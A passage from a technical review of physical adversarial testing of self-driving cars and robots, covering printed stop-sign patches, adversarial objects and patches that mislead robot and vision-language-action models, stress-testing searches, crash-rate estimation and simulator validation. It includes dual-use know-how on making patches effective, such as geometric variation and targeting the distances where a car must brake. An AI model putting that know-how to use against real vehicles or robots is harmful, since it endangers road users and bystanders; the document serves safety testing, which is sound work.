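| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

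In the paper's main result, the two cases that were unsafe in simulation produced 5 unsafe runs out of 8 on the track (62.5%), and the five that were safe in simulation produced 14 safe runs out of 15 (93.3%). The paper presents these as percentages of simulated cases, but they are percentages of track runs. In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, inched forward several times while the pedestrian dummy stood still, and then hit it.

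Eight runs are too few to establish a rate, since 5 out of 8 is compatible with anything from about 24% to 91%. The team also ran no randomly chosen cases for comparison. But track testing is slow, and eight people needed a day to complete about 25 runs, including half a day to set up the equipment. Only 2% of the simulated cases broke the rule, so 25 randomly chosen runs would probably have included at most one such case.

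The third marginal case is a good reason not to rank cases by score alone. Its simulated distance of 5.85 m was the second largest of the seven, yet one of its track runs came within 1.94 m. The team had picked it because some of its neighbours were failures, and those failures were a better warning than its own score.

The researchers replayed the recordings and attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In a fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision came from a perception failure, in which Apollo didn't detect the dummy for at least a second. A suite of only printed patches would probably have missed the other five runs.

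### Keeping the other road users plausible

Fremont's pedestrian followed a script and never reacted to the car. A search can produce a much wider range of situations if a program chooses a new move for each road user several times a second. Testers often use reinforcement learning for this, in which the program learns by trial and error which moves earn a reward.

A program rewarded only for causing crashes may learn moves that no real driver would make. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), trained a program to control the eight cars nearest a simulated self-driving car, giving the program 20 points for a crash and none for anything else. In one crash, three cars worked together to box in the car under test. An engineer could learn little from that crash about the car's safety in ordinary traffic.

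Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2018, avoids this by penalising unlikely moves. The tester supplies a model of ordinary behaviour that gives the probability of each move, such as a pedestrian speeding up. Among the sequences that end in a failure, the program looks for the one with the highest total

Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the move at time *t* and *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is its probability in the situation *s*ₜ. Suppose a collision can follow either from one sharp swerve with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or from five odd moves in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The totals are −6.9 and −15.0, so the program prefers the swerve.

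The result is the car's most likely failure under the model of ordinary behaviour. If the model underestimates how often people swerve, the program may choose a less realistic failure. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) trains its model to imitate real human drivers, then rewards moves for being natural as well as dangerous.

### From test crashes to a crash rate

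Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but does not estimate how often the car under test would crash on real roads. Feng and colleagues designed a test environment to estimate that rate. The surrounding cars normally drive as people do in large sets of recorded journeys. At critical moments, the software picks the one car most likely to cause a crash and changes the probability that it makes a dangerous move. All the other cars continue to drive naturally, so they cannot coordinate dangerous moves against the car under test.

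Crashes are far more common in this environment than in real traffic, so each one has to count for less. The weight of a run is

*W* = ∏ *P*(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *q*(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *u*ₜ stands for the other cars' moves at time *t*, *P* is their probability in natural traffic and *q* is their probability in the test environment. To estimate the real crash rate, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash and divides by the total number of runs.

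For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on 1 in 10,000 natural runs, and the test environment raises this to 1 in 10. In 1,000 test runs, the driver cuts in 100 times, and the car being tested crashes in 30 of those runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated rate is 30 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 3 crashes per 100,000 natural runs. Multiplying the natural frequency of the cut-in by the car's 30% chance of crashing gives the same answer.

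This method works only if every situation that could cause a crash has some chance of occurring in the test environment. If no car ever reverses out of a driveway, for instance, the estimated crash rate leaves out the crashes this would cause. Feng's group saw a related problem during training when the program learned only from moves it already favoured. It could miss some crashes, which made the estimated rate too low. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move at critical moments.

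Most moments in traffic are uneventful, so the program can't learn about crashes from them. The group therefore trained it only on critical moments, which in the eight-car experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps. On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took an average of 91,000 runs in the test environment, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The test environment's crash rate was about 20,000 times the natural rate before weighting, but agreed with it after weighting.

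The researchers then tested a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan, while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The crash-rate estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

That is a reduction by a factor of more than 100,000, compared with about 2,000 in most of the simulations, but the track results are less realistic in two ways. The researchers simplified the traffic model for the track, because the full version would still have required around 10,000 laps. They also sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. The track tests therefore measured the crash rate of the car's planning and control in simplified traffic.

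### A 2025 successor on real cars

Several of the same researchers later tested a commercial car. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues combined reweighted traffic with 14 scenarios, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. They ran each test case three times and failed the car on a scenario if any run of any of its cases ended in a collision.

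In simulation, a newer version of Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It failed 26 of the 33 cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away at the start, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². In the reweighted traffic, its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average for human drivers. The software received the exact positions of the other road users, so poor detection cannot explain these crashes.

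On the Mcity track in Michigan, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. In five tests a dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other five a child-sized dummy crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla had to detect the dummies with its own sensors, and it passed all ten tests. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the tests covered only two scenarios at 20 mph and ten straight passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on such cases.

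Liu's group also drove a Lincoln with Autoware through virtual traffic on the same track. They report various crashes consistent with the simulations but give no counts. In one, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late to avoid it.

### Robots that handle objects

Many newer robots use a single neural network for both seeing and acting. A visuomotor policy turns camera images directly into movements, while a vision-language-action model also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the red block". In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that one error can affect every later step of a long task. Testers therefore need to run whole tasks.

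#### An object that attracts the robot

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) computed patterns covering an object's whole surface to mislead a robot with a camera on its wrist. In simulation, the robot was supposed to reach for a soup can, and the pattern covered a mustard bottle. When computing the patterns, the researchers averaged over many viewpoints, starting with distant ones to fix the broad pattern and then adding detail for closer ones.

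A pattern designed just to disturb the robot's movements made it miss the can in only 15% of simulated runs, because the robot tended to recover once the bottle left its view. A pattern designed to draw the robot towards the bottle, and so keep the bottle in view, raised the failure rate to 82%. Solid objects also worked better than flat patches when seen from the side. At viewing angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the robot went to the solid object in 34% of runs and to a flat patch in 11%.

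The team then tested printed cubes and cylinders with a real Fetch robot in two setups, with 30 trials for each combination. The robot's target was a soup can in the first setup and a cube in the second.

| Setup and adversarial object | Missed its target: simulated | Missed its target: real | Went to the adversarial object: simulated | Went to the adversarial object: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
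| Soup can, cube | 81% | 73% | 72% | 60% |
| Soup can, cylinder | 85% | 77% | 76% | 73% |
| Cube, cube | 83% | 60% | 73% | 50% |
| Cube, cylinder | 85% | 63% | 75% | 53% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the lower real rates to lighting, shadows and printing quality. Their lighting tests support only part of this explanation. In the first setup, the robot missed its target in 67% to 73% of trials under five steady light levels, so steady brightness seems to matter little. Under changing light from a monitor, it missed in only 50% of trials. Lee and colleagues don't explain why the real rate of missed targets dropped about three times as much in the second setup.

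They also don't report how often the real robot missed its target with an ordinary object on the table, so readers can't calculate the attack gain. The share of trials in which the robot went to the adversarial object is better evidence, because a robot that fails for unrelated reasons is less likely to end up there.

#### A patch for vision-language-action models

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used versions of OpenVLA, an open model, as surrogates to compute patches, then tried the patches on other models. Each patch covered about 5% of the camera image. The researchers made one patch using simulated images and another using images of real robots. The table shows how often each model completed its task, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

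| Target model | No patch | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π₀ | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The paper labels the last column "physical", but all these results come from a simulator. They show whether a patch made from real images works in simulated scenes, which is the reverse of what a field tester wants to know. The first two models are closely related to OpenVLA. π₀ has a different design and training data, and neither patch had much effect on it.

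Lu and colleagues suggest that real scenes make the attack harder because they contain more clutter, noise, blur and perspective distortion. They add that a real robot smooths its movements and has some mechanical redundancy, which can partly compensate for bad decisions. The difference in images could help explain the gap between the two patches, but the mechanical factors can't, because those tests didn't use a real robot.

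They also tested the attack on a real robot, with three tasks repeated three times each, and the robot failed all nine trials. They don't report how often it failed the same tasks without the patch or with a plain one. In simulation, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, so a busy pattern alone probably doesn't explain the nine failures. The result is a good reason to include such a patch in a robot's test suite, but it gives little idea of how often the patch would work in other rooms or on other tasks.

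### Ruling out simulator faults and unavoidable crashes

Some searches find only faults in the simulator or crashes that no driver could avoid. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program learned that dense fog disabled the simulated car's perception and stopped it in the middle of a drive. Engineers could predict this without a search, and dense fog may be outside the car's operating domain.

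The first check is whether the situation could happen. Liu and colleagues base the ranges for their cut-in scenario on 11,701 real cut-ins. Bartocci and colleagues add basic physical limits when planning the cars' moves and discard any simulation that doesn't match the original description. These checks remove impossible movements but don't show whether the simulated camera images are realistic.

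Testers should also rerun each failing case several times, and try slightly different values. Fremont's team found that five simulations of the same case could produce noticeably different paths, because of timing in Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A failure that occurs once and disappears when the pedestrian starts a tenth of a second later may be a glitch. A failure is a better candidate for track testing if neighbouring cases also fail.

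There is good evidence that search also finds real faults. Apollo repeated unsafe behaviour on a test track that Fremont and colleagues had first seen in simulation. Liu's group found that Autoware could get stuck in a roundabout after steering around a car that edged in, and the developers fixed the bug. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a car approaching a red one because its predictions ignored traffic lights, a limitation already listed in its manual.

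To remove unavoidable crashes, a tester can calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* with a reaction time *r* needs a deceleration of

*a* = *v*² / [ 2(*d* − *vr*) ].

If a pedestrian stops in the path of a car that is travelling at 9 m/s (about 20 mph) and takes half a second to react, the car must brake at 3.9 m/s² to stop in time from 15 m away, 7.4 m/s² from 10 m and 11.6 m/s² from 8 m. Ordinary tyres can't deliver 11.6 m/s² on a dry road, so the tester should drop the 8 m case.

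Liu and colleagues compared the braking each case required with what human drivers had done in similar situations. They classed a case as high-risk if the required braking fell in the most extreme 1% of the recorded range. They dropped cases that required braking beyond anything recorded, which they considered infeasible, and cases that needed little or no response.

A braking filter can wrongly discard cases where the car caused its own problem. If the car approaches a parked van too fast, the crash may be unavoidable once a child steps out, but a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. Testers can check for this by starting the simulation several seconds sooner and running a model of a careful driver through the same approach. If the model avoids the crash, the case should stay in the suite. Steering needs a similar check, because a car that can't stop in time may still have room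 to go around.

Filters can also hide real failures. Fremont's team left out failures in which the pedestrian set off after a long delay, because the track equipment could not easily stage them, although a real pedestrian could easily do this. When calculating the crash rate, Liu's group excluded laps in which the car got stuck, even though a car stuck in a roundabout is a hazard to others. Testers should record each case a filter removes and why, and review a sample by hand.

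## Screening tests in simulation and reconstructed scenes

Track tests are slow, as Fremont's team found, and a suite can easily contain hundreds of combinations of artifact, distance, light and speed. Teams therefore try most cases in a faster setting first. They have four main options.

| Setting | What the tester can vary | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of printed patches | Nothing, once someone has taken the photographs | Few pictures of each patch, with distance and angle left to chance |
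| Patches pasted into street photographs | The patch, its size and the sign it goes on | One view of each sign, no printing and no moving car |
| Driving simulators | Nearly everything, including the car's own movement | Artificial images, which can change how a model behaves |
| Scenes rebuilt from photographs | The camera's position and angle around a real object | Lighting fixed at the time of capture, and larger errors at a distance |

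### Photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,011 phone photographs of printed patches in public places. Twenty volunteers photographed 60 patches, each about 10 inches across, from distances and angles they chose. The researchers had designed each patch to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person.

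APRICOT's photographs include the real effects of paper, daylight and a phone camera, but a tester can't retake them from other positions. Half the patches appear in 15 photographs or fewer. The researchers had no measurements of viewing angle, so annotators estimated it by eye, and they put only 1.5% of the photographs beyond 45 degrees. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about how a patch performs from the side.

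Patches built for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs, and this drop came from the smaller size of the printed patches in the picture. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the rate was 7% in digital tests and 15% in photographs. Real scenes did make these small patches less likely to cause any false detection, with the rate falling from 80% to 41%. Braunegg and colleagues did not use a plain card as a control. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that an ordinary coloured card might have caused some of the false detections.

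### Patches pasted into street photographs

To try a new patch without printing it, a team can use the benchmark that Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built from 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how to tilt and scale a patch so that it lies flat on the surface. They also matched the light by changing each colour value *P* of the patch to

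α*P* + β,

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. They estimated both by comparing the photographed sign with a clean reference picture.

The method was checked on 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. Applying the full perspective placed the patch's corners more accurately than just moving and scaling it, with an average error of 1.13 instead of 1.72. This shows that a pasted patch looks about right, but not that a detector responds to it as it would to the printed one.

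A 10-inch square patch raised the miss rates of three ordinary detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points, and a pair of 10-by-20-inch patches raised them by 46 to 54 points. Hingun and colleagues then compared their benchmark with the common shortcut of pasting a drawn sign at random onto a background. The table shows the 10-inch patch's attack success rate in a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs. The hardened detectors were trained on patched images.

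| Detector | Drawn signs | Photographed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN, hardened | 44% | 5% |
| YOLOF, hardened | 73% | 13% |
| DINO, hardened | 23% | 0.1% |

The shortcut exaggerated every result and produced some wrong comparisons. With drawn signs, hardened YOLOF looked as vulnerable as ordinary Faster R-CNN, but with photographed signs the patch succeeded three times as often against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOF. The researchers computed separate patches for the two tests, which may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from lighting. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, more than simplifying the geometry did.

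REAP gives one view of each sign, so it can't show whether a patch keeps working as a vehicle approaches. The patch sizes are also approximate, because the photographs don't show whether a stop sign is 24, 36 or 48 inches wide.

### Driving simulators

Of the four settings, only a driving simulator lets the car's reaction change what it sees next. Researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) used it to look for painted rectangles that would make a car steer off course. A car that starts to drift sees the road from a new angle and usually corrects itself, so a pattern has to work from the new position too. An earlier method needed about 1,000 simulator runs for each search. Yang's team instead recorded three slightly different drives, refined the pattern by pasting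 candidate rectangles into the recordings, and only then ran the result in CARLA. Across 40 scenarios, this took about a tenth as many simulator runs and often pushed the car further off course.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three complete driving programs from a public CARLA competition, without changing their code. Some patches made the neural network output the wrong steering, but the car stayed on course because a steering controller or a GPS-based rule overrode the network. Only pasting patches into images would have missed this. Patches meant to stop the car often worked across programs, while those meant to steer it needed more tailoring to each one.

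Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar mismatch in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacking and defending self-driving software. They built PASS, a test platform that combines simulation with real vehicles, and used it to test attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car.

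CARLA's weak point is its images. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) retrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 on CARLA data before attacking them, because the public versions did poorly on CARLA images. Retraining made the detectors usable in the simulator, but the test no longer covered the versions people use. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daytime lighting washes out a patch's colours, and they had to allow for this when computing their own patch.

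Simulated images can also change when the software does. CARLA depends on one old version of its graphics engine, according to *ALLUDE* (2026), which moves CARLA's streets to a newer version and offers 5,400 test configurations. A team that switches versions should first rerun its tests on clean signs, because the benign baseline may have changed.

### AdvScene: rebuilding a real place

A tester who wants to know how a patch will work on one particular sign can't find that sign in CARLA, and REAP shows each sign only once. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, published in May 2026, address this by building a digital copy of the real place from photographs. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. Software adjusts the blobs until the rendered scene matches the photographs, and can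 then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a picture. The method has four steps:

1. Photograph the clean object from many sides and build the blob model.
2. Pick one picture, called the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with an ordinary method.
3. Embed the patch in the blob model.
4. Render the clean and patched scenes from many viewpoints and run the target model on both.

The third step is the difficult one, because only the anchor view shows the patch. Many arrangements of blobs would look right from there, including a patch floating in front of the sign. Yuan and Zhang recolour the blobs already on the object's surface without moving them, and add small new ones to carry the fine pattern. They penalise any change outside the patch, in the anchor view and from other positions. They also fit a flat plane to the front of the object and keep the new blobs close to it, so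 the patch narrows when seen from the side, as a real sticker would.

For each scene they change nine settings: three for the direction the camera points, three for its position around the object, one for zoom and two for shifting the picture sideways or vertically. With 91 values per setting and three noise variants of each, this gives 2,457 views. The patch stays the same throughout. They define its operational envelope as

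*E* = { θ : *S*(θ) = 1 },

where θ is a set of viewing conditions and *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under them.

The 2,457 views vary one setting at a time, so they trace nine lines through the anchor view and leave most combinations untested. As a car approaches a roadside sign, however, its distance and viewing angle change together. A team using the method for the stop sign should therefore also render views along the car's actual path.

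Yuan and Zhang mapped 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Tilting the camera sideways made the least difference, since the patch keeps its size and shape in the picture. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side and moving the camera one way makes the view more oblique. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR had different envelopes for the same views, so an envelope measured with a surrogate may not hold for the detector in the car.

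### The matched test on seven real scenes

To find out whether rendered patches behave like real ones, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and stuck them on seven objects: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a book, an envelope and a laptop. They took about 305 photographs of each scene, estimated the camera's position for each, and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same position. For comparison, they also pasted the flat patch into a clean render, using software to adjust its shape to the viewpoint. They computed all the patches for one image classifier and tested them on it.

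| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
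| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All views | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The third row shows the strongest reason to rebuild the scene. Close up and from the side, the printed patch almost never worked, but the pasted patch succeeded in about 60% of views. A team that relied on pasting would have taken an ineffective patch to the track.

The paper's headline figure of 99.30% agreement with reality comes from the last row. Yuan and Zhang take the success rates over all views, 45.96% and 45.26%, and subtract the 0.70-point difference from 100. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in such a figure. The pasted patch scores 93.54% on the same measure despite being wrong by almost 60 points in one range. The average size of the error over the eight ranges was 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the pasted patch. By this fairer measure, AdvScene is still about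 three times as accurate, but the 99.30% figure greatly overstates how closely it matches reality.

Even if the average success rates matched exactly, that wouldn't show that the same views succeeded. If the real and rendered results were unrelated, they would still agree on about half the views, because each succeeds a little under half the time. Yuan and Zhang had matched pairs and could have reported how many agreed, but they give only the rates.

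Beyond 3 m, AdvScene's estimates were too high by 17 points at small angles and 15 at larger ones, while the pasted patch's were too low by 11 and 12. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the object covers fewer pixels at that distance, so small errors in the rebuilt scene or the camera position matter more. They treat the closer ranges as the reliable ones. But a car has to recognise a stop sign from tens of metres away, and the signs in the 28 driving scenes were presumably well beyond 3 m. Those scenes also involved detectors, which the matched test didn't cover. The driving results are therefore a reasonable source of ideas for track tests, but nobody has checked them against printed patches at those distances.

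The row for 1 to 3 m and over 45 degrees looks odd because the printed patch succeeded in 67% of views, more than it did head-on. The most likely explanation is that different objects make up most of the views in different rows. A team repeating this test should report results for each object separately, along with the number of photographs in each range.

### Which design choices widen the envelope

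Yuan and Zhang also used the rebuilt scenes to compare ways of computing a patch. Patches computed without simulated variation had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Slight variation, such as rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, helped a little. Strong variation widened the envelope substantially, but increasing it further brought no consistent gain.

Geometric variation contributed most to the patches' effectiveness. Patches computed with only changes in cropping, perspective, rotation, position and size did nearly as well across viewing angles as patches computed with every kind of variation, although the full set worked over a wider range of distances. Patches computed with only blur, noise and image compression, or with only reduced camera resolution, rarely worked. Penalizing unprintable colours made little difference, and encouraging smoothness helped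 slightly in some cases.

The comparison of penalties needs some caution. These tests involved no printing, so they couldn't measure the benefit of a penalty that keeps a pattern within the printer's colours. The rebuilt scenes also kept the lighting of the original photographs, and Yuan and Zhang list lighting, weather, motion blur and print defects among the factors they did not test.

REAP found that lighting matters more than geometry, which doesn't contradict this result because the two studies changed different things. Hingun and colleagues changed how they drew a finished patch, and drawing it too bright made it look much more effective. When they varied the colours while computing the patch, the miss rate barely changed. Together, the results suggest varying mainly the geometry when designing a patch, and taking care over lighting when testing it.

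### How to validate a simulator

Before relying on any of these settings, a team should collect matched pairs of tests, one real and one simulated, with the same artifact, position and lighting. The two results in a pair can disagree for trivial reasons. If the camera is at the edge of the envelope, an error of a few centimetres can flip the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses this in robot tests by simulating 20 starting points within a 2 cm square around the real one and averaging the results.

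The team can then group the pairs by distance, angle and light and compare the success rates within each range, as in the AdvScene table. It should also count the pairs in which the simulation and track results differ, and note the direction of each difference. Testing a patch that works only in simulation wastes some time, but a patch that would work on the track may never be tested there if it fails in simulation.

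If the simulator's job is to choose which patches to print, it also has to put them in the right order. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two problems with it. A simulator can rank everything correctly without following a straight line, and when the real scores are close together, ordinary noise can change the correlation drastically. They propose a ranking error called the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

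MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|.

*N* is the number of items and *R*ᵢ is the real score of item *i*. The maximum covers only items *j* that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to *i*, and is zero if there are none. The penalty for swapping two patches therefore grows with the gap between their real scores.

The following invented example compares two simulators on five artifacts.

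| Artifact | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Random pattern | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Computed patch 1 | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Computed patch 2 | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Computed patch 3 | 85% | 70% | 95% |
| Correlation with real results | | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| MMRV | | 15 points | 0 |

Simulator A has the higher correlation, but it ranks the three computed patches in reverse order. Its correlation is high only because it separates the computed patches from the two simple ones. For each of the five artifacts, the largest real gap between it and any artifact it is misranked against is 5, 5, 25, 15 and 25 points respectively, an average of 15. A team that printed the patch that Simulator A ranks highest would get one that works 60% of the time instead of 85%. Simulator B ranks all five correctly but understates patch 1's success rate by 40 points,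 so it is good for choosing patches but poor for predicting how often they will work.

Pooling results from different conditions can hide the same problem. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) constructs two simulators whose results each correlate at about 0.954 with real results for three robot-control programs on three tasks. One simulator ranks the best program first on two of the tasks, and the other does so on none. A simulator can have a high correlation just because it reflects which tasks are easy. Distance could have the same effect in patch tests, since a simulator that captures only how patches weaken with distance may correlate well with real results but fail to distinguish between two patches.

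Viola also calculates how much a team could lose in the worst case by picking the candidate that scores highest in simulation. With 15 or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 puts no limit on this loss. If no candidates tie for first in any simulated condition, the average loss is at most *K* × MMRV / 2, where *K* is the number of candidates. For simulator A, this limit is 37.5 points, and the actual loss is 25. MMRV can also miss errors in the overall ranking. A simulator can rank the candidates correctly on every task and still give the worst one the highest average, because its scores exaggerate the differences on some tasks. Viola mainly recommends publishing the full tables of real and simulated results, so that readers can check the decision they care about.

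SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks built by Li and colleagues, achieved good results, with an average correlation of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056 for six robot-control programs on three kinds of task. To achieve this, the researchers matched the simulated arm's movements to recordings of the real one, used real photographs as backgrounds, and copied real colours onto the objects and the arm. Partial realism did not reliably help. In one comparison of three programs, MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm, and 0.050 with everything matched. A comparison of three programs is too small to be conclusive, but it is a good reason to validate a simulator again after improving its graphics.

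### Dividing cases between simulation, track and road

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, argue for simulating a case whenever the result would be valid enough for its purpose. Simulation is safer, can start before the hardware exists and lets a team reuse its models. But they consider "simulation" too broad a category for this decision. The same software may offer both a simple and a detailed model of how the car moves, and the simple one may be adequate for some tests but not others. The team therefore has to judge the exact configuration it will use.

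A workable rule is to run a case in simulation if that configuration has matched real results in the same range of conditions and the remaining error is too small to change the decision. By this rule, AdvScene's errors of about 5 points or less within 3 m are small enough for choosing between patches 20 points apart, but its errors beyond 3 m are too large. Cases that don't meet the rule go to the track. Public roads are suitable only for observing what is already there, since an altered stop sign could mislead other drivers.

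| Case | Where to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing eight patches to print from a hundred | Pasted images or a rebuilt scene | Only a rough order matters, and the track will correct mistakes |
| Printed patch on a stop sign at 10 to 40 m | Track | No rebuilt scene has been checked at these distances |
| Pedestrian who hesitates while crossing | Simulation, then the track for failures and their neighbours | Timing is easy to vary in software |
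| Reflective clothing or glossy vinyl | Track | The result depends on how the real sensor responds to the material |
| Striped fences and flickering signs | Public road, recording only | They are already there, so nobody adds a hazard |

Researchers can also get ideas for unplanned physical tests from simulation results. In SIMPLER, a program called Octo-Base never succeeded at a task when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the corrected versions. Li and colleagues then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another program.

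Teams should also rerun a random sample of the simulated passes on the track. The physical car in Stocco's experiment failed on some laps that the simulated car had completed, and a team that only rechecks failures would never find such cases. Cases that the simulator can't represent also need physical testing. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that SIMPLER's software could not simulate cloth, so the researchers evaluated their cloth task only on real robots.

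## Scoring what the whole system does

Most published results for stop-sign patches report how many video frames the detector missed the sign in, but it also matters which frames those are.

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph with a camera that records 20 frames a second, and a patch hides the sign in 30 of the 60 frames from the last 40 m. The attack success rate per frame is 50%, but the effect on the car depends on which frames fail. If every other frame fails, a tracker that has already picked up the sign will probably keep tracking it. If the first 30 fail, the detector first reports the sign when the car is 20 m from the stop line, and after half a second's reaction the car has to brake at about 6.8 m/s² to stop in time. If the last 30 fail, the car may already be slowing down when the sign disappears.

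A tracker typically starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. If that number is 60, a patch has to hide a sign for two seconds straight at 30 frames a second. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) puts the required success rate at over 98.3% per frame, or 59 frames in 60. Even that rate is too low if frames are independent, because the patch would then succeed on all 60 frames only 36% of the time. But tracking can also make a brief error worse. The same paper describes an attack that misleads the tracker about an object's position, and it needed only two or three consecutive frames.

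### High frame scores without a violation

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published patches would make a car run a stop sign. They filmed printed signs with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The car had a standard tracker, Baidu Apollo's planner and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

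The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine distance ranges. But in the comparisons where the car obeyed a clean sign, none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The tracker always picked up the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to brake. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 53.1% of frames on average, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

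The 71.2% figure is also a poor measure of the patch's effect. YOLOv2, the detector in that test, never found a clean sign beyond 20 m, and it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time on average over the same nine ranges. The patch therefore raised the miss rate by about 5 percentage points.

Wang's team then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion and braking. They computed patches only for distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector could see the sign, and sampled each sign size as often as a moving car would encounter it. The violation rate rose from zero to an average of around 70%. For one attack on YOLOv5, the average success rate per frame rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but the violation rate at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%, with most of the useful improvement coming at the distances that determine whether the car can stop.

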